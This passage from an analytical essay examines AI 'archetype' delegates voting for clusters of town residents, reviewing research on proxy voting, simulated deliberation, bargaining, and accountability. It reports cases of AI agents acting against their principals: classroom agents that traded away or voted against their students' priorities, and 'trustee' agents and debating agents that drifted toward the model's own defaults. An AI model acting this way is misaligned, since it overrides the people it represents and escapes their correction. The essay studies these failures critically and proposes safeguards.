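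The results are best for questions of degree, such as how much to spend on buses, if the median answer wins. Weighting each proxy by its number of followers always selects the proxy closest to the population's median. Everyone above the median follows that proxy or a higher one, and everyone below it follows that proxy or a lower one, so that proxy is the weighted median. The error is therefore never larger than in an unweighted vote of the same proxies. For symmetric distributions of opinion, weighting also makes the expected squared error fall in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n as the number of proxies n grows.

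In the example town, 48 residents give buses a score of 2, eight give a 5 and 44 give an 8. The weighted median of the three archetypes' scores is 5, the same result as a vote of all 100 residents, even though only eight of them gave that score.

Yes-or-no votes on many issues are riskier. Cohensius and colleagues assume that each person has their own fixed probability of disagreeing with the majority on each issue. With many issues, almost everyone who usually sides with the majority has the same nearest proxy, the one who disagrees with the majority least often. That proxy then typically holds more than half of the votes and decides every issue. This can still be better than an unweighted vote among the proxies when there are very few of them or when opinion is almost evenly split, because a small committee often gets the majority view wrong.

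Archetypes can become dictators more easily. If the example town has only two archetypes, the eight supporters of step-free access share one with the 44 bus supporters. That archetype casts 52 bloc votes against the other's 48, so it wins every yes-or-no vote. Its majority depends on the eight even when it votes against ramps.

The model also suggests that the blocs in the first example fail because their members were grouped by answers to earlier questions, while the best proxy depends on the current question. If the 36 opponents in A and B could transfer their votes to C's archetype for this one proposal, and C's two supporters could transfer theirs to A's, the count would be 46 to 54, matching the residents' actual views. But residents would then have to look at every proposal, which archetypes are supposed to spare them.

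### AI voters in real elections

The largest test of AI voters gave each person their own agent. In *Generative AI voting* (2024; published in EPJ Data Science in February 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras created more than 50,000 voting personas for 363 elections, using data from three US national elections and from City Idea, a 2023 campaign in which residents of the Swiss town of Aarau voted on how to spend public money. Each persona was a digital twin based on details such as the voter's age, political views and, in Aarau, preferred kinds of project.

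Consistency here is the share of option pairs that two votes, or two results, rank in the same order. In the US elections, which offered a choice between two sides, the personas' votes were 84.5 per cent consistent with people's own. In Aarau, the figure was 28 per cent for a trial vote in a survey and 5.7 per cent for the real vote, which had many more projects.

The results of the vote were much more consistent than the individual ballots, but this depended on the counting rule. The usual rule, utilitarian greedy, funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share only on projects that voter supports.

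For example, the town of 100 might have 100,000 euros to spend. Under the greedy rule, a bus lane with 44 supporters would win even if it cost the full 100,000, leaving nothing for ramps. Under equal shares, each resident controls 1,000 euros, so the lane's supporters have only 44,000 and cannot afford it, while the eight supporters of step-free access can pay for an 8,000-euro ramp.

Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the AI voters' results were on average 69.9 per cent consistent with the human results, which was 31.6 per cent higher than under the greedy rule. Majumdar and colleagues call this a win-win, because a rule that is fairer to people is also less affected by their AI representatives' mistakes.

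A stable result under equal shares is weak evidence that the agents represented anyone well, because a rule that is insensitive to missing voters will also be insensitive to errors by their agents. Equal shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, so they tend to win whoever votes. When 80 per cent of the voters in Aarau were missing, 84 per cent of the winning projects stayed the same. The researchers point this out, and when they compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage over the greedy rule shrank to 22.8 per cent.

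Equal shares may also protect people less when they share an archetype. Twins can make different mistakes about different voters, some of which cancel out, while an archetype repeats its mistake for every member. If the eight have a delegate that rejects ramps, their 8,000 euros will go to buses under equal shares.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether AI could stand in for people who don't vote. They removed the ballots of voters whose survey answers suggested low political engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions, and had personas vote in their place. When personas represented 94 of the 126 low-engagement voters, the result recovered up to 50 per cent more of its lost consistency than when personas replaced random voters.

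All these "abstainers" had in fact voted and answered surveys, so this was not tested on residents who stay at home. Removing each person's project preferences from the personas reduced consistency by 18.1 per cent, more than removing any other kind of information. A council does not have these preferences for residents who have never answered anything.

The ballot format also matters. People's choices were 97 per cent consistent between formats such as approving projects and distributing points among them, while those of four of the models were only 71 to 76 per cent consistent. An archetype might therefore back different projects depending on which format the council chooses.

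Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had already found such effects in *LLM Voting*, which compared GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 with 180 students who voted on 24 projects in Zurich. The models' choices depended on the voting method and the order of the list. Personas based on each student's stated preferences reduced some of these biases, though these personas again represented individuals. The researchers warned that AI voters could make collective outcomes less diverse, and they found a trade-off between the variety and accuracy of votes.

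### Judging delegates by the outcome

In some decisions the group writes a joint statement instead of counting votes. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that an agent does not have to use the same words as its principal to be a good representative. It is good enough if the group's decision is worth as much to the participants as it would have been with the people themselves. In simplified notation, they measure

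gap = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(outcome with the people)], E[Q(outcome with their agents)])

Here τ is a decision process, such as a vote or a mediated discussion, Q is the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over many runs, and L measures the difference. A smaller difference means the agents represent the people better.

By this standard, the three archetypes in the first example are perfect representatives if they split their votes and poor ones if they vote as blocs. Approving an archetype therefore makes little sense unless the council also specifies the voting rule.

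The standard also doesn't count errors about individuals that cancel out in the total, even though those people's votes would be recorded for the wrong side.

Jarrett and colleagues used 1,662 discussions among groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom on divisive political questions, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion. An AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms, with one agent per participant, and tested them on people and questions that were not in the training data.

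When trained agents replaced one participant or the whole group, the estimated approval of the final statement fell little or not at all, while untrained agents reduced it significantly. One trained agent agreed with a draft on taxing wealth but warned that the tax should not be so severe that people leave the country, which was also the main point of the real participant's criticism.

However, the task was easier than what an archetype would have to do. Each agent received its principal's own written opinion on the question and only had to write the criticism on the principal's behalf. The researchers estimated approval with another AI model instead of asking the participants. They also tested only one mediator, although their definition covers a range of decision processes. They see their agents as a tool for simulation and do not propose using them to replace people in real decisions.

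The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms. If it would have ignored the eight supporters of step-free access anyway, an agent could misrepresent them without changing the outcome and still get a perfect score. A test based on outcomes is therefore unfair to minorities if the process it uses ignores them.

### Does discussion change anything?

There is a good theoretical reason to let a few delegates deliberate for many people. *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) simulated, without language models, groups that exchange arguments for and against a claim. Each argument was a positive or negative number, and the sign of the total determined whether the claim was true. In one version, everyone exchanged arguments together. In the other, people first exchanged arguments in small groups, and then a representative of each group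 took its strongest arguments to a discussion with the other representatives.

The representatives often did as well as the full group or better, although they were no more capable than anyone else. They started with the strongest arguments, and the new round of discussion broke up entrenched opinions. This suggests building archetypes from their members' strongest reasons as well as their average scores. But the simulated representatives had no agendas of their own, while a language model may bring its own tendencies to the discussion. The question also had a correct answer, and there may be none to whether bus lanes matter more than ramps.

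In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found strong signs that it does. They asked 640 personas of Korean citizens eight policy questions from national surveys. Before any discussion, the personas' answers differed from the survey by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. The researchers then put the personas into groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of debate.

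In the debates, the agents responded to each other more with every round, and 35 to 50 per cent of them changed sides. Most of this movement also occurred when they could not hear each other. In "sealed monologues", each agent saw only its own earlier contributions, yet in five of the six models tested, the groups ended in nearly the same place as in the debates. Hearing the others had a small effect in individual groups, mostly on the one question that really divided the personas.

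The starting positions also mattered little. On six of seven questions, groups ended up with similar positions whether they started unanimous on one side, evenly split or unanimous on the other. The agents seem to have drifted towards the models' default position. An agent's position changed much less when it was given a one-line reminder of where it had started.

Jang and colleagues also compared agents with a real deliberation. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 agents from individual survey records, which gave each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

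| Stage | Real panel (%) | Agents, range over six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0 | 28.7–89.0 |
| After reading material | 59.3 | 34.0–63.3 |
| After the debate | 59.2 | 30.6–49.1 |
| After sealed monologues instead | – | 27.9–48.6 |
| After a debate with reminders of their position | – | 43.2–53.8 |

The real discussion barely changed the panel's overall opinion, but with all six models, a majority of the agents ended up in favor of stopping construction. Every model could state the real result correctly when asked directly, so missing information about that result does not explain the difference.

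The agents' response to an argument also depended on its supposed source. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when an argument was presented as another participant's than when it had no source. When it was presented as the agent's own, 81 to 93 per cent switched.

None of these agents represented a preference cluster. An archetype built from many answers about nuclear power would have more information to draw on than an agent built from five facts about a person. But drift would still be a problem, because it arises during the discussion. If eight archetypes debate a street closure and agree, the council can't tell from the transcript whether the arguments or the model produced the agreement. It could also have each archetype write a monologue without seeing the others', then compare the results with the debate.

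Reminding an archetype of its cluster's position would limit the drift but make the discussion less useful for finding an agreement. That may be acceptable for a delegate, since it can report good arguments to the cluster's members and let them decide whether to change their minds.

### When all delegates make the same mistake

Archetypes that run on the same language model share its training data and tendencies. Their descriptions differ, but on a new question the model may fill the gaps in them in similar ways. Their errors would then be correlated, and adding more archetypes would help much less than if the errors were independent.

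Suppose k archetypes with equal weight each misjudge their cluster's support by a typical amount σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The typical error in the overall result is

σ × √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k)

If each archetype's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 percentage points, the total across eight archetypes has an error of about 3.5 points when the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 7.5 points when their correlation (ρ) is 0.5. At that correlation, even 4,000 agents would only reduce the error to 7.1 points.

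Nobody has measured ρ for archetypes in these studies, but Jang and colleagues provide related evidence. They found that two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second answers to a question 4 to 8 per cent of the time. Two personas with the same characteristics did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time with one model, and 51 to 93 per cent with another. Using several models may not solve the problem, since the answers from all six models, which came from four companies, turned against the reactors.

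Bloc votes make an error shared across clusters worse. If the model underestimates support by six points in every cluster of the first example, estimated support in A and B falls from 55 to 49 per cent, both archetypes switch sides, and the result changes from 80–20 in favour to unanimous rejection. With split votes, support falls only from 46 to 40 per cent.

A shared error is at least easy to correct. If all archetypes are wrong by the same amount, the council can survey a random sample of residents and adjust every archetype by the difference between the residents' answers and the archetypes' answers. With 100 answers, this would still leave an error of about 5 points, so it is worth doing only if the shared error is larger than that.

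### Bargaining for a cluster

An archetype voting for 40 members can split their votes, but when it bargains, it has to accept one agreement for all of them. Suppose 39 of the members value an early bus at 1 point and the nurse values it at 30, while everybody values a late bus at 2. The early bus is worth about 1.7 points on average, so an archetype that follows the average will trade it for the late one. The 39 gain a point each and the nurse loses 28, so the cluster gains 11 points in total even though the nurse no longer has a bus to work.

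Research on AI bargaining has mostly avoided this problem by giving each person their own agent. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. The game assigned each player private values for the colours, and players earned more by trading for chips they valued. In each of three games, they could use a different kind of help from the same AI model. An advisor suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move without asking.

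Groups with access to delegates did best. Their total gain was 0.084 higher than that of groups without AI, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain and human groups reach about 0.54. The abstract describes this increase as significant, but it is no longer significant after the researchers correct for testing several kinds of help at once (p rises from 0.033 to 0.10). The figures for groups without AI also come from an earlier experiment. Advisors and coaches made no clear difference.

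Nevertheless, when asked which they would use again, 44 per cent of participants chose the advisor and only 19 per cent chose the delegate. Zhu and colleagues explain the results by a "human filter". In games with advisors, accepted trades created more value when the AI had helped with the offer (3.2 points against 2.7), but players often changed or ignored its suggestions. Time pressure may be part of the reason they did so, because players had 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI.

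Human corrections had little to fix in the game because the agents had exact information about their players' values. The nurse's archetype lacks information about how much she needs the early bus, and her objection may be the only way to supply it. The game therefore doesn't show that a council should let archetypes bargain without interference.

In a class at Stanford University, agents had to work out such priorities for themselves. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, written by an instructor and two course assistants, describes how 30 students each trained an agent to vote on shareholder proposals. At first, the agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The agents then formed a legislature, where each had 100 tokens for buying and selling votes on three divisive proposals. The students could watch but not intervene.

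One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. Another voted against all of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason. A third changed sides on the issue that mattered most to its student. Many agents spent tokens bribing others that already agreed with them.

This was a single classroom exercise with a small model and worthless tokens, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. But the instructor's explanation is plausible. The agents had information about roughly how their students would vote, but hardly any about how strongly the students felt or what they would give up in return. A council that builds archetypes only from "agree" and "disagree" would leave out the same information.

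Vote trading would also be more dangerous among archetypes than in the class, where each agent had one vote. In the first example, persuading A's archetype to switch would move 40 votes in one deal and turn an 80 to 20 result into 40 to 60. The council could forbid archetypes from trading votes, or allow them to trade only the votes of members who have agreed to it.

### Giving false answers to move a cluster

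Residents may also try to influence their delegate by misstating their preferences, most simply by exaggerating them. Suppose five members of a cluster score a bus plan at 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, so the average is 4. If one of the members who would score it 5 reports a 10 instead, the average rises to 5 but the median stays at 4. Cohensius and colleagues cite the general result that no group of people can gain by misreporting their positions on a line if the median decides. A council could therefore use the median of members' answers as their archetype's position on each question of degree.

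But the median offers no such protection if people can choose their cluster through their answers. In the first example, cluster C contains 18 opponents of the proposal, more than they need for a majority there. Suppose five of them fill in the original questionnaire as a typical member of A would, but still give their true views on the proposal. Cluster A now has 45 members, of whom 22 support the proposal and 23 oppose it, so its archetype votes against. The bloc vote changes from 80–20 in favour to 60–40 against.

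Two supporters in B could reverse the result again by moving to A. Supporters would then have a majority of 24 to 23 in A and would keep their majority in B, by 20 to 18. The tactic resembles gerrymandering, except that voters shift the boundaries by moving, rather than politicians redrawing them.

Split votes remove most of the incentive, because the count stays at 46 to 54 whichever clusters people join. The incentive remains in bargaining, where newcomers can still change the position an archetype defends. But such a scheme would be difficult to organise, since the participants need to know roughly how the clusters will form and how their members will vote. The council can make it harder still by forming the clusters from answers residents gave before anyone knew what the next proposal would be, although older answers may be less accurate.

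## Who authorises an archetype, and how can people correct it?

Residents who give false answers to move a cluster know that an archetype votes for them, but other residents may not. A council could sort 4,000 people into eight clusters from old survey answers and have an archetype vote for each cluster without telling anyone. The members would not have authorised those votes, even if every vote matched what they wanted.

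### A correct guess is not a mandate

The nurse's sister may know exactly how the nurse would vote on the street closure, but that doesn't entitle her to fill in the nurse's ballot. If the nurse asks her sister to do it, the vote may be the same, but the nurse has control that a prediction alone wouldn't give her. She has chosen who acts for her, can give instructions, and can take the ballot back.

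People seem more satisfied when they take part in a decision themselves than when an AI represents them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget for AI safety. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people joined a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when they sent an agent that had interviewed them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

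Participants generally agreed that their agent represented their opinions accurately. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap between taking part and sending an agent. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Improving accuracy alone might therefore not make people much happier to have a delegate.

The gap was modest, though, and participants rated the two processes about equally fair. They were also online volunteers with little at stake, and each had just talked to their own agent. People who have never talked to their cluster's archetype would probably feel more distant from it.

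### What an archetype nobody chose can offer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from several views of representation that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished in 1967. One concerns how representatives get their formal position (authorisation) and how the people they represent can hold them to account (accountability). The others concern whether representatives resemble those people, are accepted by them, and act in their interest.

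Archetypes do best on likeness, because clustering is designed to produce it, but they resemble their members only in their recorded answers. An archetype can match the nurse's position on early buses, but it has no experience of waiting for one. It can also act for its members to some extent, and the council can measure how well by comparing its votes with theirs.

The members of a cluster have not authorised its archetype to speak for them. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes informal representatives, whom nobody elected but whom an audience treats as speaking for a group, for example by inviting them to a meeting in the group's place. A council does much the same when it asks an archetype what its cluster thinks. Salkin stresses that such treatment "is not a form of authorization". The council can therefore give an archetype influence, but it can't authorise it on the members' behalf.

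Voters can hold a councillor accountable by removing her, but a language model has no career to lose, so voters can only punish the council that uses it. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge points to an older meaning of accountability, in which representatives explain what they did and why. In her "selection model", people choose a representative who already shares their aims, so they rely less on punishment and more on explanations. Archetypes seem to fit this model, except that an algorithm selects them. A language model can also write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its vote. Showing members which of their answers the vote relied on would be more useful, since they can check those.

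Pitkin also wrote that a representative should act so that the represented person, though capable of judging and acting, "does not object to what is done in his name". If residents don't know they have an archetype, their lack of objections doesn't show that they accept what it does.

### The case against AI proxies, and some replies

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) judge proposals for AI representatives by six democratic values: equality, authorisation, participation, conciliation between opponents, the chance to change one's preferences, and collective intelligence. They find the idea unattractive even when they set aside inaccurate predictions.

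Lazar and Manuali's main reason is that politics has value beyond its results, and people don't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent. Agents built from a survey also treat preferences as fixed. Repeated interviews could update the agents, but people would still miss out on facing an opponent and seeing the issue from the other side. They also doubt that AI agents would be as diverse in their thinking as the people they represent. The losing side also needs a reason to accept the result. A majority vote provides one because everyone can see how it works, whereas a language model is opaque.

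The objection about diversity is stronger for archetypes, because eight agents replace thousands of people. Opacity is less of a problem if archetypes split their votes, because anyone can recount them. The losing side could still dispute the percentages that each archetype reported, and the council could settle that only by asking real members.

Delegation may also do less harm to people's willingness to reconsider than Lazar and Manuali fear. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 points when they sent an agent. Part of both figures is probably noise, since people rarely give the same numbers twice, but the difference is small. However, these participants were paying attention and rating the process throughout, whereas a resident who never hears about the archetypes' debate can't learn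 from it.

Low and Duys, who built the Habermolt platform, reply that the alternative is often to leave people out. They want to represent people whom it would cost too much to bring together, not to replace anyone already taking part. This is convincing if the council would otherwise hear only the 40 residents who come to an evening meeting, but if it would otherwise have telephoned 300 residents, the archetypes would replace them.

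Another reply is that elected representatives also only approximate the people they represent. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent voters poorly, and an earlier comparison in which 866 politicians misjudged public opinion supports this. But the reply only answers complaints about accuracy. Even if a councillor misjudges the nurse's views, voters chose that councillor and can vote her out.

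### Why supporters want everyone to have an agent

Bolder proposals avoid part of the problem by giving every citizen a personal agent. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) imagines agents that reflect their owners' opinions, ethical intuitions and views on how to allocate resources. Together they would read and vote on every legislative proposal, which Lavi sees as a return to direct democracy.

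AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a similar scheme with more room for consultation. Ballots could contain hundreds of questions, and the answers wouldn't have to be yes or no. A proxy would vote when its principal's past behaviour made their position clear, and otherwise ask them. It could also guess the principal's answers to test questions and let them correct its mistakes, which would show them how far to trust it.

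The excerpt also argues that personal proxies would help minorities. Whole communities now share one representative, so people outnumbered in every district may never have one who shares their views, and a personal proxy would give each of them a voice. This argument doesn't apply to archetypes, because they are shared representatives too. An archetype's members agree with each other more than the voters in a typical district do, but a member with unusual views is in much the same position as a voter whose party never wins. Lavi's word "owner" doesn't fit archetypes either, because no single member of a cluster of 500 can give the archetype orders.

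Even these supporters warn that people who leave the arguing to their proxies may lose the habit of taking part in democracy and start to believe the AI's version of their preferences. An archetype could make this worse by telling the nurse what "people like her" want.

Letting people choose between taking part and delegating would reduce the danger. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that democracy needs both participation and delegation, and that citizens should have some choice because they can reasonably differ in how much they want to participate. People lose that choice when a council assigns archetypes without telling anyone.

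### Should it follow people's wishes or their interests?

An archetype could also act as a trustee and use its own judgement of what is good for its members. Fulay and colleagues tested what happens when models switch roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented American voters, then had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) vote on proposals on the voters' behalf. The proposals covered five subjects on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation, as well as contested subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage.

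As a delegate, the model simply predicted each person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The total for each option was

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the future. The trustee chose the option with the higher total. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

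Suppose a street closure gives the nurse a score of 40 in the first period, because of the detours, and 60 in each later period, while open streets give her 50 in every period. If α is 1, closure wins by 340 to 300. If α is 0.1, it loses by about 47 to 56. The trustee's vote therefore depends on how much weight somebody chose to give the future, as well as on the model's guesses about her life.

On contested proposals, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's default, the answer the model gives when it isn't representing anyone. With GPT-4o, agreement with the default rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The shift was very uneven, as the table shows.

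| Voter profiles | Delegate agrees with model's default (%) | Long-term trustee agrees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19 | 62 |
| Independents | 78 | 81 |
| Democrats | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

Trustees also moved closer to expert opinion where experts agreed. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent. GPT-4o mini was an exception, mainly because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

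Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. But the models' defaults matched the experts on all the consensus issues, so the experiment can't show whether trustees followed the evidence or just their defaults. Drift towards the defaults could explain both the better-informed votes and the bias. The voters were also invented, so nobody could say whether a trustee had served them well. The models are now old, too.

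The profiles stood for individuals, but the same drift in an archetype would affect a whole cluster. It could also make opposing clusters seem to agree. In the table, the gap between Republicans and Democrats shrinks from 73 points to 24 when delegates become trustees, even though the voters' views stay the same.

Acting as a delegate is therefore the safer choice for an agent that nobody authorised. But archetypes still have to use some judgement, because they extend their members' views to new proposals. A council could let them judge facts, such as how much traffic a closure would divert, and leave members to decide how much a quiet street is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction by Andrew Rehfeld, who separates whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how they respond to sanctions, so a representative can be a delegate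 in one respect and a trustee in another.

### What Habermolt's users corrected

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) shows how people use the power to correct a delegate, although each agent represents one person rather than a group. It reports on 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Each agent writes its opinions from a free-text memory of what its user has told it. Users can edit both the memory and the opinions, and weekly emails prompt them to check.

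Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform's own service ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but there is some reason to doubt it, because opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity was 0.745 versus 0.649, where 1 is the maximum). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had plenty of information about their users. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. This evidence is fairly weak, because only 33 opinions came from such interviews and similarity is an indirect measure of accuracy.

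Low and Duys suspect that people don't check their agent when nothing depends on the outcome. A street closure would give residents more reason to check, but a letter about a cluster of 500 people is less personal than an email about words written in your name.

Corrections also came too late for some discussions. When a user corrects an agent's memory, the agent's future opinions change, but those it has already submitted elsewhere stay the same. The more discussions an agent has joined, the more work its user has to do. The platform also can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking the user.

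### When one correction affects 500 people

Low revision rates are less of a problem if people share a delegate. If 4,000 residents each had a digital twin and revised it as rarely as Habermolt's users do, about 3,650 twins would never be corrected. If the same residents were split among eight archetypes of 500 members, each archetype would get corrections from about 44 people at the same rate.

But those 44 could end up speaking for the other 456. Suppose an archetype gives bus spending a score of 4, and 44 members write in asking for an 8. If the council moves the archetype to 8 and the others do want a 4, the archetype will misrepresent 456 people. If the council instead changes only the answers of the 44 who wrote, the cluster's average rises to 4.35.

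What the council should do depends on why the nurse objects:

- If the archetype misstates what the cluster wants, the council should correct it for everyone.
- If it is right about the cluster but wrong about her, the council should adjust only her version, using partial pooling, or move her to another cluster.
- If she has changed her mind, the council should update her answers and check whether others have changed theirs too.

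The nurse usually can't tell whether the archetype is wrong about everyone or only about her. The council can find out by putting the disputed question to a random sample of about 60 members who did not send in a correction. The sample would also make it harder for an organised group to take over an archetype by sending in corrections.

Votes that the archetype has already cast need a separate rule. With split votes, an error about one resident changes one vote, but an error about a whole cluster can change hundreds. The council could treat results as provisional for two weeks and recount the votes if a confirmed error affects more votes than the winning margin. A recount would require a record of which answers each vote relied on. Low and colleagues recommend a similar record for Habermolt, with memory stored as separate items that users can trace to the opinions they influenced.

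### Safeguards

Each of the following safeguards would check something different.

| Safeguard | What it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tell residents their cluster | Whether members recognise their own views | They may accept a vague description |
| Let them switch, vote directly or leave | Whether members want this delegate | Some will never open the letter |
| Ask members when they disagree or confidence is low | Whether the prediction is right for this proposal | The model may be confident and wrong |
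| Publish errors by group | Whether a good average hides a group with a poor delegate | Small groups may provide too few real answers |
| Limit archetypes to advice | Whether an accountable person makes the decision | Councillors may follow the advice without thinking |

The council could show the nurse how her archetype and another one voted on several past proposals, without saying which is hers, and ask which one better represents her. A letter that just told her she belongs to the "practical commuters" would be of little use. If members choose the other archetype as often as their own, their assignments are no better than chance.

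People who leave an archetype need another way to be heard, or the nurse would have to choose between a poor delegate and none. She could cast her own vote, and the council would subtract her share from the archetype's total. If she prefers another archetype, the switch should take effect from the next proposal, so that people can't switch just to swing the current vote.

The hardest decision is what to do about people who don't respond. If the council gives archetypes only to residents who sign up, it has their consent, but the rest remain unheard. If it includes everyone who doesn't object, it will cover many people who never decided whether to take part. It could let archetypes vote on behalf of residents who sign up, and use archetypes for the others only to advise on what they might want.

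The proxy in the AI Frontiers excerpt consults each person as often as that person likes, but a cluster needs a common rule for when to consult its members. The council might ask a sample of members whenever an archetype estimates their support at between 40 and 60 per cent, or whenever a bargain would leave some of them much worse off. It should occasionally ask when the archetype gives a confident estimate too, because only members' answers can show whether that confidence is justified.

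Errors should be published for each cluster and for groups such as low-income residents, because a good average can hide errors that affect a group like the eight supporters of step-free access. Someone other than the system's supplier should measure the errors.

The council should publish the archetypes' instructions as well. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the final budget if they spoke later, ran on Claude Opus 5, or were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A single line in an archetype's prompt could therefore increase or reduce the influence of hundreds of people. The council can give all its archetypes the same model, message length and tone, and change the speaking order from round to round.

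Limiting archetypes to advice is the most direct response to their lack of a mandate, because councillors whom residents can vote out still make the decisions. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions but welcome them in informal public debate. Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic, but they also want agents to amplify human participation rather than replace it.

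But Salkin's account of informal representatives suggests that if councillors treat an archetype's answer as the residents' own, it has a representative's influence even if it is officially only advice. The council should therefore record in its minutes that a model predicts 55 per cent support in a cluster, not that the cluster supports the closure. It should also record how many of the cluster's members it asked.
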